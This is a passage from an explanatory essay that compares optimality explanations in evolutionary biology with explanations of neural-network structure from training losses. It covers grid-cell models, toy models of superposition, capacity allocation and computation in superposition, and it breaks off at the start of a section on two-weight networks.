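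Pallasdies and colleagues report that real neurons in several species and brain regions lie close to the Pareto optimal designs. Different types of neuron lie at different points along the range, and those with urgent tasks are presumably nearer the fast end. The neurons' closeness to the optimal designs is better evidence of optimality than a fit to one currency with an adjustable penalty, because most possible branching patterns would not have been close.

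But if the neurons had been far from these designs, the researchers could have concluded either that the neurons were not optimal or that the analysis had left out a currency. Adding a currency makes it easier for a trait to pass the test, since a design that does poorly on wiring and speed may do well on something else. The new currency therefore needs its own evidence, as an added constraint does. Pallasdies and colleagues also warn about a version of the method that infers the number of currencies from the pattern of traits across many species. The standard statistical test assumes that the traits are uncorrelated, but related species inherit correlated traits from their ancestors, so the test often detects optimisation where there is none.

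## How far training resembles natural selection

Optimality explanations should be easier to give for networks than for animals, because engineers choose the loss. How much easier depends on whether the other parts of an optimality model have counterparts in training, and on whether the loss alone determines which solution training reaches.

### Matching the parts

| Part of the model | Dung fly | Neural network |
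|---|---|---|
| Currency | Eggs fertilised per minute | The loss |
| Strategy set | All possible copulation times | Everything the architecture can compute with some choice of weights |
| Constraints | Time spent searching and guarding | The width of the layers, and the data |
| Optimisation assumption | Selection takes the population to the best time | Gradient descent converges on the weights with the lowest loss |

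The width of a layer is the number of neurons in it. The tiny network described earlier has a hidden layer of width one. This constraint creates the problem, since a hidden layer of width two could store each feature separately. The data correspond to the scarcity of females in the fly example, because the network doesn't determine them and they affect how well each option scores.

The strategy set is easier to get right for networks than for organisms. A researcher who suspects that a network could have used a different structure can often set the weights by hand and measure the loss, whereas biologists cannot build a zebra with long, strong legs to find out whether one is possible.

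### One set of weights instead of a population

Ordinary training has one set of weights, with no competing sets and no offspring, so it does not meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution. This simplifies the explanation.

Unless engineers train networks against each other, the loss for a given set of weights does not depend on other networks. Training therefore has no counterpart to the sex ratio, where selection can take a population to a state with fewer offspring. If the steps are small and use all the data, the loss falls until the weights reach a point where its slope is zero. Training also avoids the problem that inheritance caused for the zebras, where fast parents had slow foals.

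Training also differs from natural selection in its supply of variants. Both can stop at a local optimum, but gradient descent does not depend on the right mutation arising, because each step uses the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. Training can still produce by-products, because these slopes are calculated for individual weights rather than for the structures they form. If two structures share weights, a step that improves one also changes the other.

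Researchers can test a claim about a basin of attraction by rerunning training from new seeds and counting how many runs end with the same structure. If all 50 of 50 runs do, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of seeds lead to a different one. This estimate applies only to starting weights drawn in the same way, with the same architecture and settings, and for the largest models even a second run may cost too much. Because researchers can measure every weight, they can also move a trained network slightly away from its solution and continue training to see whether it returns, a direct test of stability that biologists can rarely perform on an equilibrium.

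Selection and gradient descent may build different structures even when they reach the same output. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares two kinds of network that draw the same picture of a skull. One kind came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and the other from stochastic gradient descent. The gradient-trained networks are disorganised inside, while the evolved ones mostly are not. Errors in the picture cannot explain this difference, because there are almost none. The cause is less certain, because the two histories differ in more than the method of search. Gradient descent had the skull as its target from the first step, whereas Picbreeder's users did not set out to breed one.

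### Why the loss is not the whole currency

A network with only two weights shows how the loss can leave the outcome open. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, and its task is to return the input unchanged. For an input of 1, the loss is

L = (ab − 1)²

Every pair of weights whose product is 1 has a loss of zero. The pairs differ in other ways.

| a | b | Loss | a² + b² | Largest step size at which training can settle there |
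|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.25 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 100.01 | 0.01 |

Engineers often use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step. Here it amounts to adding a penalty, λ(a² + b²), to the loss. With λ at 0.01, the best pair has equal weights and a product of 0.99. Weight decay therefore selects one kind of solution from the many with zero loss, but makes the network slightly worse at its task. Since engineers choose λ, a modeller can include the penalty in the currency.

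The step size has an effect that nobody writes into the loss. Close to a solution, one step of size η multiplies the error, ab − 1, by roughly

1 − 2η(a² + b²)

If this number is below −1, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training moves away from the minimum. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1), although both have zero loss.

Noise and the starting weights matter as well. If e is the error on a particular step, working through the update without weight decay gives

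new value of (a² − b²) = old value × (1 − 4η²e²)

With very small steps the bracket is almost 1, so weights that start unequal stay unequal. With larger steps the gap between them shrinks, but only while there is error. If the data are noisy, the error never disappears permanently, and the weights keep moving towards equal size long after the average loss has stopped improving much.

Larger networks show similar effects. Simon and colleagues report that small starting weights, noisier batches and weight decay all strengthen a tendency to learn some components of a task before others. They also reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three neurons. With the large network's output multiplied by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with those of the three neurons, so that its neurons formed three clear groups. With the output multiplied by 30, the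 loss still fell, but the weights hardly moved and no such groups formed.

The optimiser, the rule for turning slopes into steps, can also affect the result of training. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that it affects what kind of solution a network learns as well as how fast, and that engineers should choose optimisers with this in mind. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) makes the same point about financial forecasting, where different optimisers can produce different functions whose errors on new data are statistically indistinguishable.

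A defender of optimality explanations could reply that training still minimises the loss plus extra terms that describe the effects of noise, step size and other factors. Theorists have derived approximations of these extra terms for some cases. But part of the currency is then not known in advance, so researchers have to derive it from the learning rule or infer it from the trained network. Inferring it raises the same inverse problem that biologists face.

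### Modularity from a cost on connections

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) deliberately added a second part to the currency and looked at what else changed. They evolved small networks by simulated mutation and selection, without gradients. Each network received eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and had to detect whether certain patterns were present on both sides. Populations of 1,000 networks evolved for 25,000 generations.

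In one version of the experiment, selection depended only on the share of correct answers. In the other, it also favoured networks with a low connection cost, which was the sum of the squared lengths of their connections. The cost counted only a quarter of the time, so that performance mattered more. The researchers ran each version 50 times with different seeds.

They wanted to know whether the networks would become modular, meaning that their neurons form clusters with many connections within them and few between them. Their measure, Q, compares the number of connections inside clusters with the number expected in a random network.

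| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs that put left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |

Networks with perfect performance existed at many levels of modularity, so selection for performance alone would not have favoured modular ones. But the perfect networks with the lowest cost were modular, so selecting for low cost produced modularity even though modularity was not part of the fitness calculation.

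This is unusually good evidence for a by-product, because the effect disappeared when the researchers removed its supposed cause. The cost also increased modularity on a task that required information from all eight pixels together, where dividing the work between left and right would not help. When Clune and colleagues replaced the cost with a random number, modularity did not rise in the same way. To test whether the supply of variants could explain the result, they made mutations remove connections ten times as often as they added them, but selection for performance alone still did not produce modular networks.

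Networks selected only for correct answers gave fewer correct answers than networks selected for both correct answers and a low connection cost (bottom row of the table). The researchers suggest that the cost helped by leaving fewer connections to adjust and by pushing populations out of regions that did not contain the best networks. A modeller who knew the exact currency and made the optimisation assumption, that selection would maximise it, would therefore have been wrong about the networks selected only for correct answers.

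Modularity also helped networks adapt. When the question changed to whether a pattern was present on either side, networks evolved with the connection cost typically needed 3 generations to adapt, while the others needed 65. Clune and colleagues are therefore reluctant to call modularity just a spandrel, since selection for adaptability might later increase it. But a later benefit would not explain how modularity first arose, just as the snails' use of the hollow in their shells to hold eggs does not explain how the hollow arose.

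It is less clear whether gradient descent would give the same result. Clune and colleagues mention an earlier study in which networks that learned under a penalty on long connections became more modular. Another researcher did not find the effect with other learning algorithms. Adding the same term to the currency may therefore produce a structure under one process but not another.

### The grid-cell dispute

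A rat's brain contains grid cells, each of which fires when the animal is at any point of a hexagonal lattice covering the floor. Place cells, in a neighbouring region, each fire at one or a few locations. Grid cells seem to help with path integration, or tracking one's position from one's own movements. Several research groups trained networks to path integrate, found units that resembled grid cells, and concluded that the task explains why brains have grid cells.

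Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, give the most developed version of this argument. Their networks receive a simulated animal's velocity and have to output the activity of simulated place cells. The results depended on two modelling choices:

- With broad place cells and no further restrictions, the networks developed square grids.
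- With place cells that were active near one spot and suppressed in a ring around it (a "centre-surround" pattern), they developed irregular patterns.
- With centre-surround place cells and a rule that hidden neurons could not have negative activity, they developed hexagonal grids.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, had already challenged earlier work of this kind. They trained more than 11,000 networks, mostly with settings close to those that had produced grids before. Most learned to estimate position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed anything like grid cells, even though a network with a single grid-like unit counted as having them. Networks that had to output plain coordinates or simple bell-shaped place cells tracked position without grids. Grids appeared reliably only with one centre-surround output. When they made those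 outputs more like real place cells, with varied sizes and several locations per cell, the networks still tracked position accurately but the grids disappeared.

A short calculation shows why the surround matters. For simplicity, suppose the animal moves along a line. Let an output cell's activity at distance d from its preferred spot be

f(d) = exp(−d²/2σ²) − ½ exp(−d²/8σ²)

where σ sets the width of the central bump and the subtracted term is the surround. Any such curve is a sum of waves. The strength of the wave with frequency k is proportional to

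F(k) = exp(−σ²k²/2) − exp(−2σ²k²)

F(k) is zero when k is zero and largest when k² = ln 4/(1.5σ²), which corresponds to a wavelength of about 6.5σ. A hidden layer that has to reproduce these outputs efficiently will use waves close to that length. In two dimensions such waves can run in any direction, but the constraint that activity can't be negative favours combining three of them at 60 degrees to one another, which makes a hexagonal lattice. Without the surround, only the first term of F(k) remains, and it is largest at k = 0, so no repeating pattern is favoured.

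With σ at 12 centimetres, the wavelength is about 78 centimetres, and doubling σ doubles it. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same dependence in trained networks, where grid spacing increased with the output width the programmer chose. Presenting that spacing as a prediction from the task would therefore be a mistake.

The calculation does not involve velocity or path integration. Sorscher and colleagues also obtained hexagonal grids in a network that does not path integrate, and they describe centre-surround outputs as essential in their summary. The two sides therefore agree about much of what happens in these networks, but disagree about whether the task is responsible for the grids. Schaeffer and colleagues have the better evidence on this point, because the grids persist without the task if the outputs are kept, but disappear when the outputs are changed, even if the task stays the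 same.

In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answer a reply from Sorscher's group. By their account, Sorscher's group took the criticism as a charge of hidden fine-tuning and argued that grids survive changes in the output width. Schaeffer's group responds that Sorscher's group varied the width only from 11 to 13 centimetres, whereas grids often vanished over a range of 8 to 20. Sorscher's group had also released code that produced square lattices from bell-shaped outputs. Schaeffer's group found that these lattices depended on randomly switching off many units during training, and on particular learning rates and optimisers. Other settings removed the lattices without harming path integration.

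*Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) had similarly reported that hexagonal grids appeared only with a low learning rate and a strict cap on gradient size, and that faster learning produced four-sided grids instead. Grid shape thus depends on the learning rule as well as the loss.

More recent work gives the task a smaller and more exact role. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, separate several facts about grid cells that earlier work treated as one. Real grid cells come in groups called modules, whose members share the same lattice, shifted to different positions but not rotated. Models that only have to encode position can produce hexagons, but without this alignment. Adding path integration corrects the alignment, because a step north then always has the same effect on which cell in the module fires next. To produce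 several modules with different lattices, a model also needs an accuracy measure that rewards distinguishing easily confused positions.

This explanation is better because each part of the objective accounts for a different feature of the cells, but it is still incomplete. In standard networks trained to path integrate, cells that respond in parallel bands seem to track position, and the network can do so without its grid cells. Brains apparently track position differently. New models also still depend on settings other than the task. The networks in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) developed grid-like cells with every seed, but not when the researchers masked more of the input during training. Agreement across seeds therefore shows only that the starting weights made little difference, not which of the fixed settings produced the structure.

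### Do networks and brains share constraints?

The grid-cell research is based on the idea that evolution and training should arrive at similar solutions if both optimise a system for the same task. Some neuroscientists argue that hard tasks have few good solutions. Others stress that training and natural selection are similar kinds of search.

Elber-Dorozko objects in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience* that a brain's abilities often do not come from separate optimisation for each task. Someone who had never seen a light bulb might notice its heat and build a radiator to explain it, but the radiator would not show that the heat comes from a thin wire meant to produce light. A machine optimised for moving through water would probably resemble a fish, and would reveal little about how people swim with bodies that also have to walk. A network trained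 only to tell zebras from tigers might just check for black and white, which would not work for an animal that also has to recognise many other things.

The usual answer is that the networks predict brain activity. One network trained to classify objects predicted about half of the variation in the activity of individual neurons in a high-level visual area of monkeys. Elber-Dorozko accepts this as useful evidence but denies that it settles how the brain does the task, since very different computations can be correlated. When researchers applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor running video games, they found transistors that seemed to be specific to Donkey Kong, although chips are not designed that way. Schaeffer and colleagues add, on evidence they call preliminary, that networks with more varied activity tend to predict neurons better, perhaps only because the statistical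 fit has more patterns to draw on.

Elber-Dorozko objects to assuming a shared solution before checking what else constrained the brain, but does not claim that different histories always produce different mechanisms. Models built around a single task have succeeded for some abilities, such as how certain birds locate sounds by comparing when they reach each ear.

Explaining a network's ability by its training loss avoids the mistake of treating one trait as separately optimised, as long as the loss measures exactly that ability. For many abilities of large networks, it doesn't. A language model that can add numbers may have learned to do so while learning to predict text, with the same weights used for both. Researchers who work out the best possible circuit for addition and expect to find it in the model are assuming that training optimised addition separately, and they may describe a circuit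 the model doesn't have.

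## Deriving a network's structure from its loss

Researchers looking for an addition circuit in a language model have to guess how strongly training on text rewarded addition. They can avoid guessing by studying small networks whose loss measures exactly the ability they want to explain. Elhage and colleagues built such a network for storing features, and it is still the clearest case of deriving a network's internal structure from its loss.

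### The toy model

The network receives a list x of n features and compresses it into a shorter list h of m numbers. It then tries to recover x:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns, and Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The list b contains one adjustable constant per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction in which the network stores feature i. The network also reads feature i along Wᵢ, so feature j adds (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ to the output for feature i. The product Wᵢ·Wⱼ is zero if the two directions are at right angles and negative if they point away from each other.

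The loss is

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each feature is active with probability p, and then takes a random value between 0 and 1. Otherwise it is zero.

The currency is the loss L, the strategy set is every possible choice of W and b, and the constraint is that h has only m numbers, so at most m directions can be at right angles to one another. The trade-off is between the error from ignoring features and the error from storing more than m of them, which makes some features overlap and disturb one another's outputs. Elhage and colleagues call this interference.

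Without the final ReLU, the loss is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Storing more features lowers the first sum, and overlap between them raises the second. In this linear version, a network can't lower its loss by storing more features than it has dimensions, so the best network keeps the m most important ones and drops the rest.

The ReLU changes this because it sets negative interference to zero. Two features stored in opposite directions, as in the tiny network described earlier, then interfere only when both are active, which seldom happens if both are rare.

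Trained networks changed with sparsity as this suggests. Elhage and colleagues gave a two-dimensional network five features of varying importance. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the others. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Features at neighbouring corners of the pentagon have positive dot products, so the ReLU cannot remove all of the interference. The networks compensated with slightly negative constants, which cut off small positive numbers, and with longer weight vectors, which restored the size of the true signal.

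### Two features in one dimension

We can work out the smallest case exactly. Take two equally important features and one dimension, and compare two ways of using it.

The network can keep one feature and guess the other. The best guess is the mean, p/2, and the cost is the variance of the feature it dropped. The mean square of that feature is p/3, so the cost is

p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4

Alternatively, the network can store the features in opposite directions, with weights 1 and −1. It makes no error unless both features are active, which happens with probability p². It then outputs the difference between them for the larger feature and zero for the smaller one, so both outputs are wrong by the smaller value. The smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 has a mean square of 1/6, and there are two outputs, so the cost is

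2 × p²/6 = p²/3

| Probability that a feature is active | Keep one, guess the other | Store both in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.9 | 0.098 | 0.270 |

Opposite storage gives a lower loss than dropping a feature when p is below 4/7. This advantage depends on the ReLU. Without it, the outputs would be x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, and the loss would be 2p/3, which at p = 0.1 is more than twice the loss from dropping a feature.

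This calculation compares only two of the many codes in the strategy set, and changing either one moves the threshold of 4/7. If the network had to output zero for a dropped feature instead of the feature's mean, the loss from dropping it would be p/3, and opposite storage would have the lower loss at every p below 1. We can also improve the shared code slightly by using weights √c and −√c. The best c is (8 − 5p)/(8 − 6p), which is a little more than 1, and it raises the threshold to about 0.58.

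We could also miss a code. Elhage and colleagues compared three codes for this case: keeping the first feature, keeping the second, and opposite storage. Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, then solved for the exact loss without the constants b. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, he reported another minimum, with both weights near 1/√2, where the network outputs the average of the two features for each of them. With equal importance, the loss from averaging is p/3 − p²/4. Keeping one feature and guessing the mean of the other gives the same loss, but only with constants. Without them, averaging has a lower loss than keeping one feature, and also a lower loss than weights of 1 and −1 when p is above 4/7. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realised this could be a solution for uncorrelated features.

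The threshold also depends on the values of the features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the same case with features that are always 1 when active. When both features are active, both outputs are wrong by 1, so storing the features in opposite directions gives an expected loss of 2p². They compare this with a network that outputs zero for the feature it drops, whose expected loss is p, and get a threshold of 1/2. If that network outputs the dropped feature's mean instead, the threshold falls to 1/3.

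The useful predictions are therefore about how the best code changes with the circumstances. If the second feature has importance I, with I no greater than 1, opposite storage beats dropping it when

p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

For a feature one tenth as important as the other, the threshold drops from 57% to 16%. Sharing should be most common between features that are rare and similarly important. Elhage and colleagues found this pattern when they trained networks over a grid of sparsities and importances. The boundaries between dropping a feature, having it share a dimension and giving it its own dimension were mostly sharp.

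### Allocating capacity by marginal gains

Comparing codes one at a time soon becomes impractical, because the number of possible arrangements grows quickly with the number of features. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, ask instead how much of the available space each feature should get. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

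The sum in the denominator includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features of equal length in opposite directions have a capacity of 1/2 each, and five features pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon have 2/5 each. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions.

The best allocation follows from the kind of reasoning that told us when a male dung fly should leave. Suppose that a little more capacity for feature A would lower the loss by more than the same amount would for feature B. Moving some from B to A then improves the network. At the optimum no such move can help, so all features that share dimensions must have the same marginal loss reduction. In symbols,

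−∂L/∂Cᵢ = λ whenever 0 < Cᵢ < 1

where λ is the same for all of them. A feature gets no capacity if even its first bit of capacity would lower the loss by less than λ. It gets a whole dimension if the last bit still lowers the loss by more than λ.

Sharing also requires diminishing returns. If each addition of capacity lowers the loss more than the one before, the loss is lowest when some features get a whole dimension and the others get nothing. The argument assumes that extra capacity never raises the loss and that, for any allocation within the limits, some set of weights can produce it.

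To get numbers, Scherlis and colleagues use a network that squares its hidden values instead of applying a ReLU. It has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σvᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and it has fewer neurons than features. The solution depends on k, the features' kurtosis, which measures how far their variation comes from rare large values. For features that are active with probability p and then uniform around zero, k = 9/(5p). When k is above 3, the best capacity is

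Cᵢ = [(k − 1)/(k − 3)](vᵢ/λ) − 2/(k − 3)

cut off at 0 and 1, with λ chosen so that the capacities add up to the number of dimensions.

This example has four features in two dimensions and uses p = 0.1, which gives k = 18. The importances in this table are made up, and the rest follows from the formula.

| Importance | Best capacity | Loss reduction per unit of extra capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 8.0 |
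| 0.6 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.4 |

The two middle features share a dimension and have equal marginal values. The most important feature would gain more from extra capacity but already has a whole dimension. If p rises above 0.6, k falls below 3 and returns stop diminishing. The feature of importance 0.6 then gets the whole second dimension, and the feature of importance 0.4 gets nothing.

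Scherlis and colleagues trained networks of this kind with six features and three neurons, varying the importance of one feature and the sparsity of all of them. The results closely matched the predicted map. At p = 0.1, the theory predicts that the feature whose importance varies will share dimensions with the other features when it is between about 0.18 and 2.1 times as important as each of them. Once it is 2.5 times as important, it should have its own dimension at any sparsity.

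That last rule does not hold in Elhage and colleagues' ReLU network. With six features in three dimensions, a feature can share a dimension even when it is orders of magnitude more important than the rest. Many features also stay at a capacity of almost exactly 1/2 over a wide range of conditions because they form opposite pairs, whereas capacity in the squaring network changes smoothly. We therefore cannot predict a network's arrangement from the general principle of equal marginal gains without the details of its activation function and task.

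Capacity also describes only the geometry of the weights. Shi and colleagues point out that it does not measure how accurately the network recovers a feature or whether later layers use that feature.

### How closely trained networks match the predicted optimum

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) tested such predictions on a much larger scale in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*. They trained Elhage and colleagues' ReLU network on 10,000 equally important features, with about 50 active at a time, and varied the width m.

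Their calculation starts from an assumption about the form of the best code. Some number r of the features have directions of equal length, and all the others have length zero. The r directions spread out as evenly as possible, so that the mean squared overlap between two of them (after scaling each to length 1) is

(r − m)/(m(r − 1))

This is close to 1/m when r is much larger than m. Guo and colleagues treat the interference from all active features as random noise whose size depends on this overlap. They find the length, the constant b and the number r that minimize the loss. They do not adjust any of these to fit the trained networks, so the prediction could easily have failed.

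A dropped feature costs the same amount at every width. A stored feature suffers from interference, which increases with the number of active features and falls as the network gets wider. Narrow networks should therefore drop some features, and wide ones should store everything. If E features are active on average out of n, the changeover should come at a width proportional to

E log(n/E)

Reducing the number of active features from 50 to 10 should shrink the critical width by a factor of nearly four. Beyond the critical width, doubling the width should roughly halve the loss.

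The trained networks matched the calculation well. In the narrow ones, some features had appreciable lengths and the rest had almost none, although all the features were statistically identical. The number of stored features rose with width, and the critical width rose as more features became active, both about as predicted. The loss also followed the predicted curve, including the bend where the networks began to store every feature.

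The calculation was less accurate when some features were active more often than others. For wide networks, it predicts that this unevenness doesn't affect the loss, but the trained networks had a lower loss when the frequencies were uneven. The calculation gives every stored feature an equal share of the space, whereas the networks gave more to the common ones. Guo and colleagues extended the theory to allow unequal shares, and it then correctly predicted that unevenness lowers the loss, though the predicted values are accurate only when the unevenness is slight.

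A dung fly that departs from the predicted optimum might be imperfect, or the model might be wrong, and we can't tell which from its copulation time alone. With a network, we can measure the loss directly, and a loss lower than that of the supposed optimum shows that the modeller left a better option out of the strategy set. Such a result also means that a match with Guo and colleagues' prediction doesn't prove that training found the best code, since their optimum is an approximation and the true one may be somewhat better.

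Training can also fail to reach the optimum, as it often did in Elhage and colleagues' networks with five features in two dimensions. The pentagon has the lowest loss when all five features are active about equally often. Once one feature is about 2.5 times rarer than the others, dropping it and storing the remaining four as two opposite pairs gives a lower loss. The best networks switched arrangements where the two loss curves cross, while others ended up in the arrangement with the higher loss. McGrath's exact solution for two features shows how this can happen. For some settings the loss has two separate minima, and the better one can have a much smaller basin of attraction.

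These tests all depend on knowing how many features there are, how often each is active and how much each matters. The researchers chose those numbers for the tests, but nobody knows them for a language model, and Elhage and colleagues list measuring them as an open problem. Shi and colleagues describe one attempt to avoid this problem by treating each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature. In that case, the theory predicts that loss falls in proportion to 1/m. A fit to openly available language models gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with the predicted 1. This result is encouraging, but the analysis examined the geometry of only the final output layer, and other causes could produce a similar exponent.

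### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

Storing a feature is different from computing something new with it. A network performs computation in superposition when it computes more non-linear functions than it has non-linear neurons. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network that seemed to do this, and two later papers changed how people understand the result. Stefan Heimersheim co-wrote all three papers, so the researchers were largely correcting their own work.

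Shi and colleagues describe the dispute in detail. Braun's network received 100 features, most of them zero and the rest between −1 and 1. It had to output the ReLU of each one, using a single layer of 50 ReLU neurons. One neuron can compute the ReLU of one feature perfectly, so the obvious solution handles 50 features and ignores the other 50. The trained network had a lower squared error than this solution, so Braun and colleagues concluded that it was computing more than 50 of the ReLUs by sharing neurons among them.

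Their network had another way to lower the loss. It placed the 100 features along random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carried them past the neurons to the output. Random directions in such a large space are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles, so a little of each feature leaked into the outputs for the others.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that this amounts to asking a plain network for

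ReLU(x) + Mx

where the table M contains the leaks. A network could do better than the obvious solution by fitting part of Mx, without computing a single extra ReLU.

Bhagat and colleagues then varied M. The advantage over the obvious solution grew with the size of the leaks up to about 0.03, which is roughly how much random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap. The advantage vanished when they removed M, and also when they continued training a network without the leaks it had been trained with. The neurons' weights had concentrated in the 50 directions along which M is strongest, as we would expect if the neurons were fitting M. Shi and colleagues point out that these results come from single runs without error bars. Bhagat and colleagues also did not work out everything the network was doing. Still, the disappearance of the advantage is strong evidence that it came from the leaks.

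A short calculation would have raised the same suspicion. Each neuron contributes a fixed pattern to the 100 outputs, scaled by how active the neuron is. Whatever the 50 neurons do, the outputs therefore always lie in a 50-dimensional slice of the 100-dimensional space of possible answers. The correct answers vary independently and by equal amounts in all 100 dimensions, so at least half of that variance lies outside any such slice. If a feature is active with probability p, the variance of its ReLU is p/6 − p²/16, and the squared error is at least

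50(p/6 − p²/16)

The obvious solution has a squared error of 50p/6. With p = 0.02, this is within 0.75% of the lowest squared error that any network with 50 neurons could reach. This bound covers every code the neurons could use, unlike our one-dimensional comparison, which covered only two. Any larger improvement on the obvious solution therefore had to come from some other part of the set-up.

It also explains why squared error leads to sharing in Elhage and colleagues' network but not in this one. Their network applies a ReLU after its last set of weights, so its outputs do not have to stay in a slice, and the ReLU can remove interference. A network that ends with a weighted sum cannot remove it.

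### Changing the exponent

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and trained the plain network on the 100 functions. With squared error, it learned 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. They then replaced the square of each error with its fourth power, keeping the task and network size the same.

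The exponent should matter because, for a given total squared error, any exponent above 2 gives a lower loss when the error is spread over many outputs than when it is concentrated on a few. For example, the squared errors add up to 1 whether one output is wrong by 1 or 50 outputs are each wrong by about 0.14, but the fourth powers add up to 1 in the first case and only 0.02 in the second. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim chose the fourth power for this reason, expecting it to favour a network that handles all the features moderately well over one that handles half of them perfectly.

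They found this by measuring how unevenly the error was distributed across features, dividing the standard deviation of the features' errors by their mean. A network that handles half the features perfectly and ignores the rest scores 1, and the networks trained on squared error scored 0.999. With exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, the score was between 0.028 and 0.046 and hardly varied across ten seeds.

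They also worked out how the networks trained on the fourth power do it. Each feature has a codeword, a set of 5 to 7 neurons that it activates. A feature's weights are about 0.34 to the neurons in its codeword and about −0.02 to the others, so when the feature is positive, the ReLU sets the neurons outside its codeword to zero. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. A codeword contains about five and a half of the 50 neurons on average, so two randomly chosen codewords share only about 0.6 neurons on average, and two features that are active together seldom interfere much. The output weights roughly undo the input weights and recover each feature from its codeword.

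To test this account, they took the activity that one feature produced and moved it to the neurons in another feature's codeword. They tested only pairs with codewords of equal length, and in 100% of these the network's strongest output was then the second feature. This result is not very surprising given the output weights, but it confirms that the set of active neurons encodes which feature is present, while their exact levels of activity matter much less.

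A more demanding test is to rebuild the network from the description. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the codewords and replaced all the individual weights with three numbers: one input weight for neurons in a codeword, one for neurons outside it, and an output scale. The rebuilt network had 1.13 times the trained network's loss, while the obvious solution had about 28 times, so the description captures most of what the network does. It doesn't explain why the weights within a codeword vary, although neurons in more codewords tend to have smaller weights. The network also outputs only about 81% of the correct value for an active feature. They attribute this to interference, since smaller outputs also leak less into the outputs for inactive features.

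Braun and colleagues had inferred from their network's low loss that it shared neurons, since sharing would explain the loss. But fitting the leaks would explain it too, and the loss of one network wasn't enough to tell which explanation was right. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim instead changed the exponent, the supposed cause, and predicted what would happen. If the exponent had made no difference, their explanation would have failed. Their result supports the contrastive explanation that these networks share neurons among all 100 features, rather than serving 50 and ignoring 50, because their training penalized large errors especially heavily.

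Clune and colleagues found the same kind of evidence when they added a connection cost. In both cases the researchers changed only the currency, which biologists can rarely do.

The experiment shows which code training reaches under each loss. It does not prove that the shared code is optimal for the fourth-power loss, although none of the codes that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed by hand did better than the trained network. The experiment also covers only one simple task and a loss that engineers seldom use, so it gives little reason to think that larger networks compute this way.

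Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found the effect of the exponent again in 400 small networks of various widths. They measured the interference that remains when the best linear readout recovers each feature, and compared it with the minimum possible for any code with the same number of features and dimensions. In networks trained on squared error, the interference was 19 to 32 times that minimum, as we would expect if they barely represent some features. In networks trained on the fourth power, it was within 0.02% of the minimum.

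That last figure is not evidence that training optimised anything, because nearly any random code is close to this minimum. Borobia and colleagues also measured codes made of random numbers, which came within 0.05% of the minimum without any training. Closeness to the best wiring designs is more informative for a real neuron, because most of its possible branching patterns are far from them. The evidence that the loss matters is the large difference between the two sets of trained networks.

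Random codes do almost as well in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network too. They replaced the trained codewords with random ones, with five neurons per feature and ten features per neuron, then rearranged them to reduce the overlaps. Networks built from these codes had 1.12 times the trained network's loss, slightly less than the 1.13 they got from the trained codewords with the same three numbers. The fourth-power loss therefore explains why each feature has a small codeword that overlaps little with the others, but not why a feature has its particular codeword.

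## Structures that the loss leaves undetermined

In a network with only two weights, we can work out exactly what the loss settles and what depends on the starting weights.

### Two weights and one product

We can use the earlier network with output abx, but with a target of 2x. For an input of 1, the loss is

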